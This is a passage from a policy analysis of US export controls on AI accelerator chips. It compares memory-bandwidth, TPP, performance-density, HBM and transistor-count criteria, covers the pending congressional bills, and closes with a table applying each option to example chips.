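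BIS used bandwidth as a criterion again in April 2025, but in a licence requirement addressed to individual companies. NVIDIA (2025) says the government told the company on April 9 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other circuit that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also applied to AMD's MI308 and equivalent chips.

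The H20 has a memory bandwidth of about 4,000 gigabytes per second and a link bandwidth of 900. The word "combination" is hard to interpret without a formula. If it means the sum, 4,900, it covers no additional chips, because a chip below both individual figures is always below their sum. It would matter only if BIS used a lower combined figure or weighted the two kinds of bandwidth differently.

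Memory bandwidth matters because the processor has to read most or all of a language model's weights from memory for each word or part of a word it generates. With 70 gigabytes of weights and one user, an H20 can read them about 57 times per second and an H100, at 3,350 gigabytes per second, about 48 times. The H20 is therefore about 20% faster at generating text, although its TPP is less than a sixth of the H100's. IFP, a think tank that had urged BIS to stop the sales, gives the same 20% advantage for running models.

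IFP proposed two permanent rules. BIS could control any datacentre AI chip packaged with HBM if the HBM would need a licence when shipped alone, or it could add memory bandwidth to TPP and PD as a third measure. IFP considers the first simpler, because BIS could reuse its existing definitions, and the second more flexible, because BIS could adjust the bandwidth threshold.

Nvidia's plans show a weakness in the HBM rule. After the April requirement, Nvidia said it would develop a chip for China called the B30, which the Congressional Research Service describes as using GDDR7 graphics memory instead of HBM. A bandwidth limit would apply to either kind of memory. It would not cover most server processors, since they use slower memory; the Xeon 8592+, for example, reads ordinary memory at about 360 gigabytes per second. Intel makes some Xeons with HBM, and these could fall under either rule.

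A memory limit is also easy to check on a finished product, because a short test program can measure its bandwidth and an X-ray can show the memory stacks. The limit is of little use for loose dies, which have no memory yet. BIS could count the bandwidth that a die is designed to support, but that would not cover every compute die. In an MI300X, only the I/O dies connect directly to memory.

### The bills before Congress

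Congress may soon put a chip limit into law. In July 2026, Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it and two other export bills to the final package, according to Faisal (*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of December 4, Congress had not passed that package.

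The Overwatch bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips, and the MATCH Act would restrict chipmaking equipment.

A ban on Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, would be a poor fit for chips made of several dies. It would cover the small B30 but none of AMD's products, so a workable definition needs numbers. A TPP limit anywhere between 15,800 and 36,000 would separate the H200 from a whole B200. But half a B200 has a TPP of 18,000, so it would fall under a limit of 20,000. A limit of 17,000 would cover it, but would also cover the MI325X, which BIS now considers case by case. A limit on memory bandwidth wouldn't help, because half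 a B200 has less of it than an H200. PD works better, because it is about 22 for either a whole or half B200, assuming dies of 800 square millimetres, compared with 19.4 for an H200 and 8.7 for an MI325X.

### What a foundry can check

The foundry presumption uses facts that factories can check, but transistor count is a crude measure of AI performance. A cache and a block of multipliers can have the same number of transistors, and Apple's M3 Max laptop processor has 92 billion, more than an H100. If BIS turned the presumption into a fixed limit, it would control many laptops. Designers' attestations currently prevent this.

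HBM would be a more selective warning sign, because few ordinary products have it. BIS used it in Red Flag 19, together with a count of 50 billion transistors. CSET objected that server processors rarely contain HBM, so the warning would miss most server processors that reach the thresholds. It asked BIS for a warning sign that did not depend on HBM, and the later presumption applies without it.

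### Stable rules or tight ones

The Semiconductor Industry Association wants controls that are simple for companies to follow and for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to enforce, and that take account of what buyers can get from other countries. The association has an obvious interest, since its members account for more than 99% of the US chip industry by revenue, but sudden changes do cost companies money. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments after the April 2025 requirement. One commenter on the 2022 rule raised a different problem for small companies, telling BIS that those without export specialists would either break the rules unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe.

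A fixed threshold covers more products as chips improve, however. The association says the TPP of some members' products grew nearly fourfold over two years. It raised this to show that a low-volume exemption would soon be too small, but the same growth is pushing server processors into 3A090. A simple rule therefore needs regular revision to keep ordinary products out.

IFP wants revision for the opposite reason. Fixed limits give designers a target, and IFP says the H800 was on sale for almost seven months before BIS blocked it. When IFP wrote, Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion. IFP recommends a government technical team to forecast which kinds of chip will matter, so that BIS can act before large orders arrive.

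For finished accelerators, the history of the A800, H800 and H20 supports IFP's case. Nvidia knew exactly what it was selling and could adapt to a new limit within months. The association's case is stronger for loose dies, because the company shipping them may not know their TPP, let alone that of the final package. A more precise limit would not help a foundry that has no reliable figure to compare with it.

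### The choices compared

The table applies each choice to the same four objects, all for datacentres. The small die is a quarter of the imaginary chip and ships alone, before assembly into the full package. The H20-class dies share a package but have separate memory. The server processor is the Xeon 8592+ at its faster clock. The board row assumes two identical packages on each board. Each of the last four rows shows the result of its own test alone, without the present TPP and PD limits.

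| Choice | Die with a TPP of 1,500 | Two H20-class dies | MI300X | Server processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present text | Outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.a | 3A090.b |
| Each die measured separately | Outside | Outside | 3A090.a | Outside |
| Sum over the board | Outside | Higher tier | Higher tier | Higher tier |
| TPP floor of 800 | 3A090.a | 3A090.b | 3A090.a | 3A090.b |
| Die judged by its final package | 3A090.a | 3A090.b | 3A090.a | 3A090.b |
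| Area of compute dies only | Outside | 3A090.b | 3A090.a | 3A090.b |
| October 2022 speed and link test | Outside | Outside | Covered | Outside |
| Memory bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s | Outside | Covered | Covered | Outside |
| Packaged with controlled HBM | Outside | Covered | Covered | Outside |
| Advanced process and 30 billion transistors in the final package | Presumed 3A090.a | Presumed 3A090.a | Presumed 3A090.a | Presumed 3A090.a |
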